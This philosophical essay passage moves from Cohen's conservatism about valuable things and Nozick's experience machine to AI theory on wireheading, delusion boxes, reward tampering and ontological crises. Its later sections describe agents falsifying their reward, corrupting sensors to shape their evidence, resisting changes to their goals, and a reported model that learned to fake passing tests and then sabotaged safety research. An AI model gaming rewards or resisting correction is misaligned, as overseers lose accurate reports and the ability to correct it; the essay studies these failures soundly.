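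Cohen thought that we can value a thing as the particular valuable thing that it is, as well as for how much value it has. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would see no loss in destroying a painting or a building if at least as much value were created elsewhere. But if we value the painting itself, we have a reason to regret its destruction that an equally good replacement doesn't remove. If that is the right way to respond to valuable things, we have a reason to keep them even when replacing them would produce somewhat more value. In Cohen's words, "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

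He had two further reasons. One is personal value, which a thing has because of its special relation to somebody, as an old blanket might have for its owner. The other is that we should accept some things as given rather than treat everything as material to improve. Most of the essay is about particular value, which would give even a stranger a reason to keep the thing.

Cohen's bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book of that name in which the essay appeared, expresses it as a condition. If *x* and *y* are the values of an existing thing and its possible replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is, we should replace it only if

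y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose a statue has a value of 10 and its particular value is 5. A sculptor offers to melt it down and use the bronze for a statue worth 11. The gain of 1 is less than 5, so we should refuse. If the new statue would be worth 100, the gain is 90 and we should accept, though we would still have something to regret. We would be indifferent between the original and a replacement worth 15, but only because we chose 5 as the particular value. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about a draft of the essay, quotes Cohen telling readers not to expect him to say how much weight the bias should have against other considerations. Cohen argues that we could be right to refuse the statue worth 11, but without that weight his argument doesn't settle whether we should.

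We can compare his view with three simpler utility functions. If *s* is the existing statue and v(i) is the value of statue i, they are:

U_this = 1 if *s* exists at the end, and 0 otherwise

U_count = the number of statues at the end

U_sum = Σ v(i), added over all the statues at the end

| Option | U_this | U_count | U_sum | Cohen, with a particular value of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the statue | 1 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
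| Replace it with an exact duplicate | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace it with a statue worth 11 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Replace it with a statue worth 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep it and add a duplicate | 1 | 2 | 20 | 25 |

An agent with U_this refuses every replacement, including the masterpiece, and doesn't care whether anyone adds a duplicate. An agent with U_count doesn't mind any of the replacements but wants as many statues in the square as possible. An agent with U_sum accepts the sculptor's first offer and doesn't mind an exact duplicate, as we'd expect if v depends only on what Moore called a thing's nature. Of the four views, only Cohen's implies that we should keep the statue when offered the duplicate or the statue worth 11, but give it up for the one worth 100.

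### Problems with an extra weight for existing things

Bader's main objection is that the new statue will also exist once somebody has made it. If existing things get an extra 5, the new statue's value will rise from 11 to 16, compared with 15 for the old one, so we should replace the old statue and the bias disappears. Cohen could answer that the new statue's extra 5 doesn't count yet, because whether it exists depends on our choice. Then we should refuse the replacement beforehand, because 11 is less than 15, but if somebody replaces the old statue anyway, we should be pleased afterwards, because 16 is more than 15.

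The order of events can also matter in a way that seems arbitrary. Suppose we could replace the statue with one worth 14 or one worth 18. Only the second exceeds the original by more than 5, so we should choose it. But if we choose the statue worth 14 by mistake, it then has an extra weight of its own, and replacing it with the one worth 18 would gain only 4, so we should keep it.

We can avoid both results by fixing the list of things that get extra weight. Suppose the agent's utility function adds 5 for this statue, by name, and nothing for later ones. After a replacement the agent still thinks 15 was better than 11, and if it chose the statue worth 14 by mistake, it will correct this when it can. But it will never cherish anything made after the list was complete. If it adds new things to the list as they appear, it will cherish them, but its utility function will keep changing and Bader's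 problems will return. Cohen seems to have wanted us to cherish new things too, since he said that future things deserve the same respect as existing ones.

Future things raise another difficulty. Suppose a storm will certainly destroy the statue, and we can only choose which of two others will replace it. One of the new statues will exist, but neither is certain to. Bader argues that if Cohen sees nothing to regret when a particular replacement is certain, he should also see nothing to regret here. But then the bias seems to be toward having some statue on the plinth rather than a particular one.

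Cohen didn't say what we should do about bad things. If an existing statue with a value of −10 counts for −15 because it exists, replacing it with one worth −12 looks like an improvement. The new one then counts for −17, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like an improvement too. After ten such replacements, the statue is worth −30. Cohen could say that the bias applies only to good things, but he would need to explain why.

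He would also need to say how the extra weight depends on value. Suppose we can save either a statue worth 100 or twelve figurines worth 8 each, 96 in total. If each object gets an extra 5, the figurines count for 156 and the statue for 105, so we should save the figurines. If the extra weight rises steeply with value, we might have to save the statue even when the figurines are worth more in total.

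Bader concludes that Cohen was right to object to treating things as dispensable containers of value but chose the wrong remedy, because giving a thing more value still treats it as a container. He suggests that existing things may instead have a status that we must respect. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes several versions of conservatism and prefers one he calls object-affecting. Roughly, the reason to keep the statue comes from what replacement would do to it, and leaving another statue unmade does nothing comparable to that statue.

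Other philosophers explain the same judgements without appealing to particular value. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. If the old statue has 10 units of value for its looks and 4 for its history, it is worth more than a new one with 11. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) instead appeals to people's attachment to things in their lives and the pain of losing them.

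We can distinguish these explanations by imagining a fine statue that a sculptor finished yesterday and nobody else has seen. It has almost no history, and we can suppose the sculptor isn't attached to it. If it still seems wrong to melt it down to make one that is 10% better, the reason can't be history or attachment, which favors Cohen's explanation. Many people will object much less to melting down this statue than one that has stood in a square for 200 years. That suggests history and attachment explain a good deal of the appeal of Cohen's cases, though perhaps not all of it.

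### A perfect duplicate and the need for a history

U_this is always 0 or 1, but it needs more information than the other functions. Suppose a foundry cast two identical statues, down to the scratches, and one is in a gallery while the other is in storage. The owner wants the one her grandfather bought to be in the gallery, and it is. During the night somebody swaps them and leaves no other trace. If we describe only what the statues are like and where they are, the description is the same before and after the swap, so any utility function of that description must give the same number both times, even though the owner's utility should have fallen from 1 to 0.

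Her utility function therefore has to take a history as its input. If a history h is a sequence of states (s₀, s₁, …, s_T), she can use

U_this(h) = 1 if the statue in the gallery at time T is the same statue that her grandfather bought at time 0, and 0 otherwise

We could instead give each statue a permanent name and include the names in the description of the present state. This is convenient, but we would have to know what happened during the night to assign the names correctly, so the names only summarise the history.

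We also need a rule for what counts as "the same statue." We might say that a later statue is the same as an earlier one if a continuous series of stages connects them, or we might require that it keep at least half its original material. Suppose restorers replace a different 5% of the original bronze every year. After 11 years only 45% of the original is left, so the statue in the gallery is still the same statue under the first rule but not under the second. After 20 years none is left. If an assistant has saved all the pieces and put them together in the basement, the first rule identifies the gallery statue as the grandfather's, while the second identifies the one in the basement. An agent with U_this would guard whichever statue its rule identified, and decision theory doesn't determine which rule we should give it.

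History can matter without making a thing irreplaceable. Someone who values one of Diana's dresses because it belonged to her will reject a perfect copy, but might happily exchange the dress for another that she wore just as often. That person wants a thing with a certain kind of history. Someone who wants this particular dress would refuse the exchange. Both people would reject a copy, so we need to offer a second genuine dress to tell them apart.

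### Can a fine enough description excuse anything?

Once utility functions can depend on the whole history, we can make almost any behaviour look rational. The philosopher John Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering, because staying home would be cowardly. We can't assign utilities to the three options that fit these preferences, since home would have to be above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home.

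Maurice can reply that there are four outcomes, because staying at home is restful if he has turned down Rome but shameful if he has turned down the mountains. A utility function can then represent his preferences. But anyone with circular preferences could divide the outcomes more finely in the same way, so the requirement that preferences not be circular would never rule anything out. In the extreme case, we can take any object, such as a kettle, and write a utility function that assigns 1 to the histories in which it does exactly what it did and 0 to all others. The kettle maximises this function perfectly, but we learn nothing about the kettle from that.

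Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if cowardice really is a reason against one of them. This prevents the theory from becoming empty, but we need some view about value before we can apply it. Whether a statue and its exact duplicate may count as different outcomes depends on whether it is rational to care which one we have, and Cohen and a strict follower of U_sum disagree about that.

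A weaker requirement may be enough to describe an agent's goal. We can say in advance which extra fact matters to the agent, then check whether that fact explains many different choices. A collector with U_this should refuse to trade her statue for an exact duplicate or a better statue, and she should pay for a guard and for records that would reveal a secret exchange. If she trades it for a duplicate and a free lunch, we were wrong about her goal. We can't make such predictions with the kettle's function, because we can write it only after seeing what the kettle did.

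### Children and the copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom reported that children were less likely to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy, than for a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, children aged three to six saw a scientific-looking machine that could apparently copy any object. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen put in the replicas. A quarter of the children refused to let anyone copy their favourite object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

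*Significant Objects Meme (18)* (Glenn, 2010) quotes more figures from the science journalist Jonah Lehrer. The experimenters tested 43 children, who chose the duplicate 62% of the time when an ordinary toy was copied. Four children refused to have their attachment object copied. That matches the university's figure of a quarter only if about 16 children were asked to let the machine copy an attachment object, since four is only 9% of 43. Lehrer took the 62% to show that children preferred the duplicate toy. But if each of the 43 children chose once, we would expect a result at least that high about 6% of the time even if they had no preference. It is safer to conclude that they didn't mind having a copy.

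The ordinary toy matters because children who were merely afraid of the machine, or expected it to make bad copies, should have been wary of using it on that toy too. The children may still have been more worried about small mistakes in something they slept with every night. The university also describes a girl called Laurel, who lost a toy mouse and received a knitted copy. She was delighted with the copy but never became as attached to it. She could see that it was different, though, so her case doesn't show how she would have felt about a perfect copy.

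The children with blankets may have wanted that very blanket to be safe, or they may have wanted to have it. Hood and Bloom's second study partly avoids this problem because it asked six-year-olds about things that didn't belong to them. The experimenters put a goblet in the machine and said it was special either because it was silver or because it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but that the Queen's goblet was worth more than any copy. They may have cared only that it had been the Queen's, in which case they would have valued another of her goblets just as much.

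More recent experiments suggest that children value such objects for who owned them, not simply for being unusual. *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects* describes three studies of children aged 5 to 11 at schools in Ormskirk, England, with 67 taking part in the first. The children gave objects one or five gold stars. They gave more to the possessions of famous heroes than to similar things belonging to ordinary people, even when the object was Harry Potter's broken glasses. But they gave fewer to attractive things belonging to famous villains than to ordinary people's, although Darth Vader's helmet is just as unusual as Iron Man's mask. The effect of ownership grew stronger with age.

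Attachment to particular objects also varies between cultures. In Scientific American's *Passion for Possessions*, Hood reports that about 60% of Western children become inseparable from a toy or blanket, compared with 38% in a study of Japanese children, who more often sleep beside their mothers. He also describes an experiment in which students wanted much more money for a mug they had just received than other students would pay for an identical one. Economists call this the endowment effect. It differs from attachment to a particular object, because a student who won't sell her mug for $6 might still readily swap it for an identical one. Most of the children who let Hood and Bloom copy their blankets wouldn't swap the original for the copy.

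The children could only respond to what they believed about the blanket. If the accomplice had secretly returned the original and the experimenter had called it the copy, a child would presumably have been just as unhappy, even though she was holding the blanket she wanted.

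## Why would an agent that wants an object not settle for believing it is there?

An agent can act only on what it believes, but it can still want an object itself and not just the belief that the object is there. Suppose an adult swaps a child's blanket for a copy. The child will sleep soundly if she thinks it is the original. Her belief explains why she is content, but not what she wanted. If she finds out about the swap, she will ask for the original back, and having slept well won't console her.

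### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined scientists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know you were in the tank. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and that our refusal shows that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

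Nozick later described a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family, although the critics only pretend to admire him and his children secretly detest him. The man enjoys believing that his children love him, but he wants them to actually love him. On Nozick's account, he takes pleasure in his family's love because he thinks it is real, so offering him the pleasure alone would leave out the thing he was pleased about.

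People can refuse the experience machine for reasons other than a goal about an object. Nozick also thought that we want to do things and to be a certain sort of person, and that nobody can do either in a tank. To separate these motives, he imagined a result machine, which produces in the real world any result you would have produced. Someone who wanted only that the cube stay on the desk should be glad to leave it to the result machine. Nozick was disturbed by the idea of machines living our lives for us, so he wanted, at least in part, to do things himself, much as some donors want to do the giving themselves.

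He relied on his readers to share his reaction, and most do. When Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the original case to first-year students, 84% preferred reality. But de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, had already suggested another explanation, *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer things as they are. He asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some heard nothing about their real lives, others heard that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third group heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

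Weijers tried to write a case in which neither life was the status quo. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine, and must now choose one life permanently. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) offered American online workers a permanent place in an experience machine, and told some of them that all their friends and relatives had already gone into separate machines.

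| Survey | Choice | Preferred reality | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers 2013 | Nozick's original case | 84% | 79 |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 54% | 24 |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 13% | 24 |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for Monaco | 50% | 24 |
| Weijers 2013 | Boris, happier in the machine | 45% | 77 |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 90% | 81 |
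| Weijers 2018 | A place for yourself | 58% | 140 |
| Weijers 2018 | The same, with friends and family in machines | 32% | 101 |

De Brigard's groups were so small that the results for the unknown life and Monaco differ by only one student. The prison result is too large to dismiss that way, but few people would choose prison over comfort for any reason. Weijers's figures allow a better estimate of status quo bias. He divides the fall of about 40 points between Nozick's case and Boris's into 16 points for removing distractions from the story, 12 for choosing on someone else's behalf and 12 for making neither life the status quo. If that is right, the bias accounts for less than a third of the fall.

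Rowland objects that the machine in the Boris case offers a far more pleasant life. Someone can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure, as someone can value a statue and still exchange it for a masterpiece. When both lives were equally happy, nine in ten people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said anything like this when explaining their choice. If indifferent people had chosen at random, the eight choices for the machine would suggest at most about 16 indifferent people, leaving around 65 who preferred reality, but they may not have chosen at random. Nobody should be completely certain that only pleasure matters, so even a convinced hedonist has a reason to choose reality when they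 can do so without losing any pleasure. The encyclopedia calls this the freebie problem.

In an experiment by Hindriks and Douven, described in the same entry, 29% of people accepted a version of the machine, but 53% accepted a pill that gave similar pleasure. The pill changes how someone feels without giving them a false picture of the world. The two scenarios differ in other ways, such as a pill being more familiar than the machine, but the result is what we'd expect if people mind the false beliefs more than the artificial pleasure.

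In the surveys, people seem to care a fair amount about reality compared with other things, though much of this seems to depend on who they would be with. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the reluctance to plug into an experience machine to psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. He may be right about many people. But to show that an agent can want a thing rather than the belief in it, we only need to describe one that would refuse the machine for that reason, and computer scientists have done so without relying on surveys.

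### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an idealised learning agent a *delusion box*, which lets it rewrite its own inputs. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box. The box runs the program on the resulting observation, and the agent receives the output. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would reprogram it.

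An agent that maximises a reward signal will use a box that can change its input, because the reward is part of that input. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent expects an average of 0.8 from honest work. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing. Trying the box is worth at least P, because a working box can show a reward of 1. Not trying it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), even if we assume full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P passes 1/(2 − 0.8), or about 0.83.

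Removing the reward signal doesn't solve the problem. Ring and Orseau's second agent has a goal it can achieve once, and each step of delay halves the value of achieving it. But they define the goal as a pattern in the agent's observations, so the right sequence of pictures satisfies it even if the agent never gets the object. Suppose that fetching a cube takes ten steps and that the box can show the right pictures in three. The agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 2³⁻¹⁰, which is 1 in 128.

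A third agent, which wants to predict its inputs correctly, programs the box to show something easy to predict. Only the fourth, which wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, mostly leaves the box alone, because the box can't teach it anything about the world outside. But we couldn't use this agent as a caretaker, because it would lose interest in the cube once it knew exactly where the cube was.

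An agent that has settled for a false reward signal may still work hard to protect it. Ring and Orseau went on to consider agents whose own code the environment can alter. In a simple case, the best policy for a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, since its reward stays at 1 as long as nothing changes that code. The reward-maximising agent can also go on reasoning and receiving information about the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward.

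### Judging the box before using it

The agent that refuses the box differs from these in what it adds up. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward agent as one that chooses the action *a* with the highest expected reward,

V_reward(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

and a utility agent as one that chooses the action with the highest value of

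V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

Here B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action *a* will lead to state *s*, B(r | s) is its probability of receiving reward *r* in that state, and u(s) is the utility of the state. The reward doesn't appear in the second formula.

Suppose a robot is supposed to bring the prize cube back to its desk, and receives a reward of 1 if the camera shows the cube there. It can fetch the cube, which works with probability 0.8, or stay where it is and make the camera show a cube. The robot knows all this.

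| Action | Resulting state | B(s \| a) | Reward r | Utility u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Cube on the desk, camera honest | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch | No cube, camera honest | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the box | No cube, camera shows one | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reward agent and a utility agent both value fetching the cube at 0.8. The reward agent values the box at 1, so it uses the box. The utility agent values the box at 0 because it expects to get only a picture of a cube.

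The utility agent decides whether to use the box while it still knows what the box does, and it evaluates the result with the utility function it has then. If the box also wiped the agent's memory of the trick, the agent would later see a cube on the desk and believe that it had succeeded. It can foresee that it would be satisfied, but its utility function gives that satisfaction no weight. We could build an agent that does give it weight by replacing u(s) with the confidence the agent will have in state *s* that the cube is there. That agent would score the box, with the memory loss, at 1 and would use it. So an agent can want to believe that the cube is there, but this is a separate goal and needs a different formula.

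A utility agent usually has a reason to keep its camera accurate. If the robot can try again whenever it sees an empty desk, with the same chance of success, an accurate camera raises the probability of getting the cube from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The robot values accurate reports only as a means to getting the cube. If fetching were impossible and nothing else could bring the cube back, both actions would be worth 0, and the robot would have no reason to use or avoid the box.

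### When the model is wrong

The example assumed that the robot had a correct model of the world and that someone had defined u in terms of it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard developed this approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from both the model's internal states and the record of what the agent has seen and done. An observation can then change the agent's estimate of the world without itself counting as a success. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard compares this with watching a film, which updates his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

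In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) also uses the approach to explain why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his wife. He values them now, so he counts this as bad, even though his later self might not.

Such an agent can still fail if its model is wrong. Hibbard's example is a man who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard calls such failures serious, and much simpler than wireheading. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the robot's model can't distinguish the cube from a life-size photograph of it, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to "cube on the desk" if it props up the photograph. Propping up the photograph is then worth 0.95, and fetching the cube only 0.8.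 The robot will therefore prop up the photograph, as a reward agent would if the photograph fooled the camera.

If we improve both robots' models so that they can recognise photographs, the utility agent will throw the picture away and look for the cube, while the reward agent will leave the picture where it is as long as the camera keeps producing reward. Until we make that correction, though, the mistake in the utility agent's model has the same effect as a mistake in its goal.

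The more actions an agent compares, the more likely it is to choose one that its model overrates. If the model badly overrates one action in a thousand, independently of the rest, an agent that compares three actions has about a 0.3% chance of finding an overrated one, while an agent that compares a thousand has a 63% chance. The agent will tend to choose that action because it looks so good. This is one form of Goodhart's law, roughly the rule that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it.

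Some critics have a more basic objection. The function u takes a description, perhaps a list of numbers in a computer's memory, and returns a number. The designer reads one entry as "the cube is on the desk", but the arithmetic contains no reference to a cube. They say a powerful enough maximiser would simply change the entry. On this view, the utility agent is a reward agent whose signal is further inside the machine.

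The conclusion conflates two things an agent might do with u. The agent could try to make u return a high number, and would then overwrite the entry. Or it could use u to compare the results it predicts. If the second agent's model includes its own memory, it predicts that overwriting the entry would leave a false entry in memory and an empty desk, which u scores as 0. The formula for V(a) describes this second agent. A programmer could still build the first by accident, or leave the agent's memory out of its model, so that it failed to foresee what tampering would do.

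The other half of the objection is harder to answer. Something has to make the entry stand for the cube instead of for anything that looks like a cube, including photographs. We said the robot was mistaken about the photograph because we knew what the designer meant. If the entry goes up for both cubes and photographs, another observer could say that the robot wants cubes or photographs and is making no mistake. People's thoughts about their children are also patterns in a physical system, and we don't usually infer that people care only about the patterns. This shows that such a pattern can refer to something outside the system, but not how the designer can make the robot's entry do so.

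### Learning the goal from a signal the agent can corrupt

Few designers could write u by hand for anything more complicated than a cube on a desk, and in a neural network they may not know what the internal states represent. They may therefore want the agent to learn u, often from the reward. In Everitt and Hutter's version, *value reinforcement learning*, a person called the principal has the true utility function u*, observes the state s, and sends a reward equal to u*(s). The agent treats the reward as evidence about u* rather than trying to maximise it. But the reward passes through the agent's sensors, which the agent can alter.

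An example with a chess-playing agent shows that treating the reward as evidence isn't enough. The agent is considering two utility functions, both of which give 0 to a neutral position. The true one, which has a probability of 2/3, gives −1 to a losing position, and the other gives it +1. The agent can choose the neutral or the losing position, and can also set its sensor to show any reward.

If the agent loses the game with the sensor fixed at +1, it will see a reward of +1 in a lost position. The first utility function can't produce that reward, so the agent will conclude that the second is certainly true and that losing is worth 1. The agent foresees this, and a neutral position is worth only 0, so it chooses to lose. It has arranged its evidence to support the goal that was easier to satisfy, without anyone tampering with its utility function.

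Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to limit which actions the agent may consider. They give it two ways to predict rewards. B(r | s) is the probability that it will actually observe reward *r* in state *s*, whatever has happened to the sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that *r* is the true utility of *s*, given its uncertainty about u*. An action is permitted only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might lead to. In the chess example, the agent is certain to observe +1 if it loses with a fixed sensor, so B is 1. But only the second utility function gives a loss +1, so C is 1/3. The two don't match, and the agent may not do it. With an honest sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

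When every permitted action meets this condition, the value of an action simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where C(u) is the agent's present probability that *u* is the true utility function, and the sum covers every state and every such function. The observed reward has disappeared, as it did for the utility agent. The agent can still learn from rewards, but it can't plan to push its beliefs about u* in a direction it has chosen. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk, though seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door is the sort of thing the constraint prevents.

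They tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, combining five conditions of the world with four sensor settings. The ordinary reward agent always chose the setting that showed the maximum reward of 3. In most versions of the simulation, every action permitted to the constrained agent left the sensor accurate. The constrained agent needed only two states known to be free of tampering to work out the probabilities of ten possible utility functions.

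The theorem covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend it to a long series of actions, and how much it matters if B and C match only approximately. A few kinds of tampering also pass the test. In the chess example, the agent is allowed to fix its sensor at 0, although it gains nothing by doing so. They also point out that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion. If the agent considers a function that gives high utility to a state *because* the sensor is stuck, the constraint won't make the agent care about the chessboard.

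The model is also limited by its assumption that the principal sees the state itself. In an office, she may see the desk only from across the room. If a photograph of the object deceived her, the resulting reward would pass through a working sensor and accurately reflect her opinion. The robot couldn't determine from the rewards alone whether she values photographs or can't tell them from the object.

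Later research on *reward tampering*, which means interfering with the process that determines an agent's reward, distinguishes changes to the rule that calculates the reward from changes to the information the rule receives. Either can raise the reward. An agent that judges every plan by its present rule has no reason to switch to one that is easier to satisfy, for the same reason that Hibbard doesn't take methamphetamine. But it may also resist when its owners want to change the rule for good reasons. Everitt and Hutter noticed a version of this problem: an agent that always pursued its current estimate of u* would try to avoid learning so that its aims stayed the same, and in an extreme case would remove its own ability to learn. If the owner decides that she would rather have a sphere on the desk than a cube, a robot that judges plans by its present u will have a reason to resist the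 new instruction, because following it could mean losing the cube.

### Do trained systems pursue the score?

Everitt and Hutter's reward agent pursues reward by definition. A system trained by reinforcement learning need not meet that definition. During training it tries various actions, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actions that preceded high reward more likely. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward can shape a system this way without becoming its goal. In his view, calling reward the system's objective confuses the tool that shaped the system with the goal it acquired.

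Suppose we train the robot with the camera locked in a cabinet, so that it never gets a chance to tamper and training never strengthens a tendency to do so. The robot may come to want the cube on the desk, it may come to want the camera to show a cube, or it may just acquire a habit of carrying cubes to desks. The rewards would have been the same in each case, so if somebody later unlocks the cabinet, we can't predict what the robot will do just from knowing that we trained it with rewards.

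One reply is that designers rarely manage to prevent all tampering. Suppose the robot could alter the camera in 5% of its training sessions and otherwise fetches the cube with a probability of 0.8. A robot that wants the cube has an average reward of 0.8, while one that wants the report tampers whenever it can and averages 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81. Training can build on this slight advantage over many rounds, but only if the robot tries tampering in the first place, so the reply limits Turner's argument more than it refutes it.

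Another reply is that some systems plan by predicting their future reward and choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward. These are much closer to Everitt and Hutter's reward agent, however they were trained. A language model is also trained on a lot of text about tests, scores and cheating before anyone gives it a reward, so it may have learned the idea of pursuing the score without ever having found a way to do so by chance.

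In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had given a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more likely to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests, for instance by sabotaging AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat but showed much less of the other bad behaviour.

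The cheating shows that training can teach a model to obtain the signal of success without doing the task, at least where the opportunity comes up in training. The model earned reward by the same cheats with or without a sentence permitting them, but what else it learned depended on what the cheating meant in context. This fits Turner's argument well, because the sentence shouldn't have made so much difference if training simply made reward the model's goal.

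A learned trick is still weaker evidence of a goal than a search for new ways to reach the same result. An agent that wants a high score has a reason to learn how the scoring works and to resist a more accurate scorer, which an agent that wants the task done should welcome. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents which broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. But an agent told to pass a test has a reason to study the scorer whatever else it wants. To find out whether it wants the score for its own sake, we would have to tell it truthfully that nobody needs the score, then offer it a way to do the task properly but score lower.

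## How can a goal keep referring to the object when the agent's picture of the world changes?

A utility agent scores the states of the world that it predicts, so its model of the world needs something that stands for the cube. But an agent that learns may replace its model with a better one that has no entry for the cube. The *ontology* of a theory or model is the set of things that exist according to it. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the agent's situation an ontological crisis. Its goal is about things that no longer appear in its model, and it can't plan until it has settled what the goal now means.

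### The diamond maximiser

The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define. The article *ontology identification* measures it by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article assumes the machine has unlimited computing power and no rivals, which leaves specifying what to make as the main difficulty.

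Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the machine's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the machine discovers nuclei, electrons and quantum fields. Its best model now contains no type-6 objects, so the count is zero whatever the machine does.

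The machine could then keep working but behave as if it cared only about diamond made of fundamental carbon. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.999 to nuclear physics and 0.001 to a universe of basic atoms, where an enormous computer made of atoms simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the machine's sensors. A factory would produce 1,000 tonnes of what we call diamond, but the machine counts none of it, so the factory is worth 0. If some peculiar signal would lead to one gram of diamond outside the simulation, the signal is worth 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 grams, and the machine will send the signal instead of building the factory. The programmers can't prevent this by allowing only atomic theories, because the giant simulator would then be the simplest permitted explanation of the quantum experiments.

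Intuitively, the machine should now count nuclei that have six protons and share electrons with four other such nuclei. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and treats it as an open problem. The new ontology also makes distinctions that the old one didn't. A carbon-14 nucleus has six protons and forms the same bonds as other carbon, but it has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. The old definition doesn't settle whether a lattice of carbon-14 is diamond, because the people who wrote it didn't know about neutrons. If we insist on six neutrons, we also reject the carbon-13 that makes up about 1% of the carbon in an ordinary diamond. The article compares this with asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities we value in people and lack others. Learning more about brains helps us describe the case, but we still have to decide what we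 value.

People still valued diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus, so they must have some way of keeping a goal through such changes. Perhaps they never tied the word "diamond" to a theory, and used it to mean whatever the stones in their rings were made of, which chemists could then identify. A machine could imitate this by searching each new model for something that fits a rough description, such as things bonded to four similar things, but silicon also fits that description because it has the same lattice. The machine could instead look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but a person can forge those pictures. It could also ask its programmers, provided that "programmer" still refers to something in the new model.

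The problem could arise long before a machine found a new theory of matter. A realistic machine would use several levels of description, reasoning about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and its utility function would then need to be rebound to that representation.

### Translating the old goal

De Blanc proposed a procedure for carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one. The idea is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and look up its utility there. The translation may be uncertain, so it is a set of probabilities φ(t | s), the chance that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. The new utility is then

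U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To find φ, we treat both models as predictors of what the agent will see and what its actions will do. We choose φ, along with a second translation from the old model to the new one, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible.

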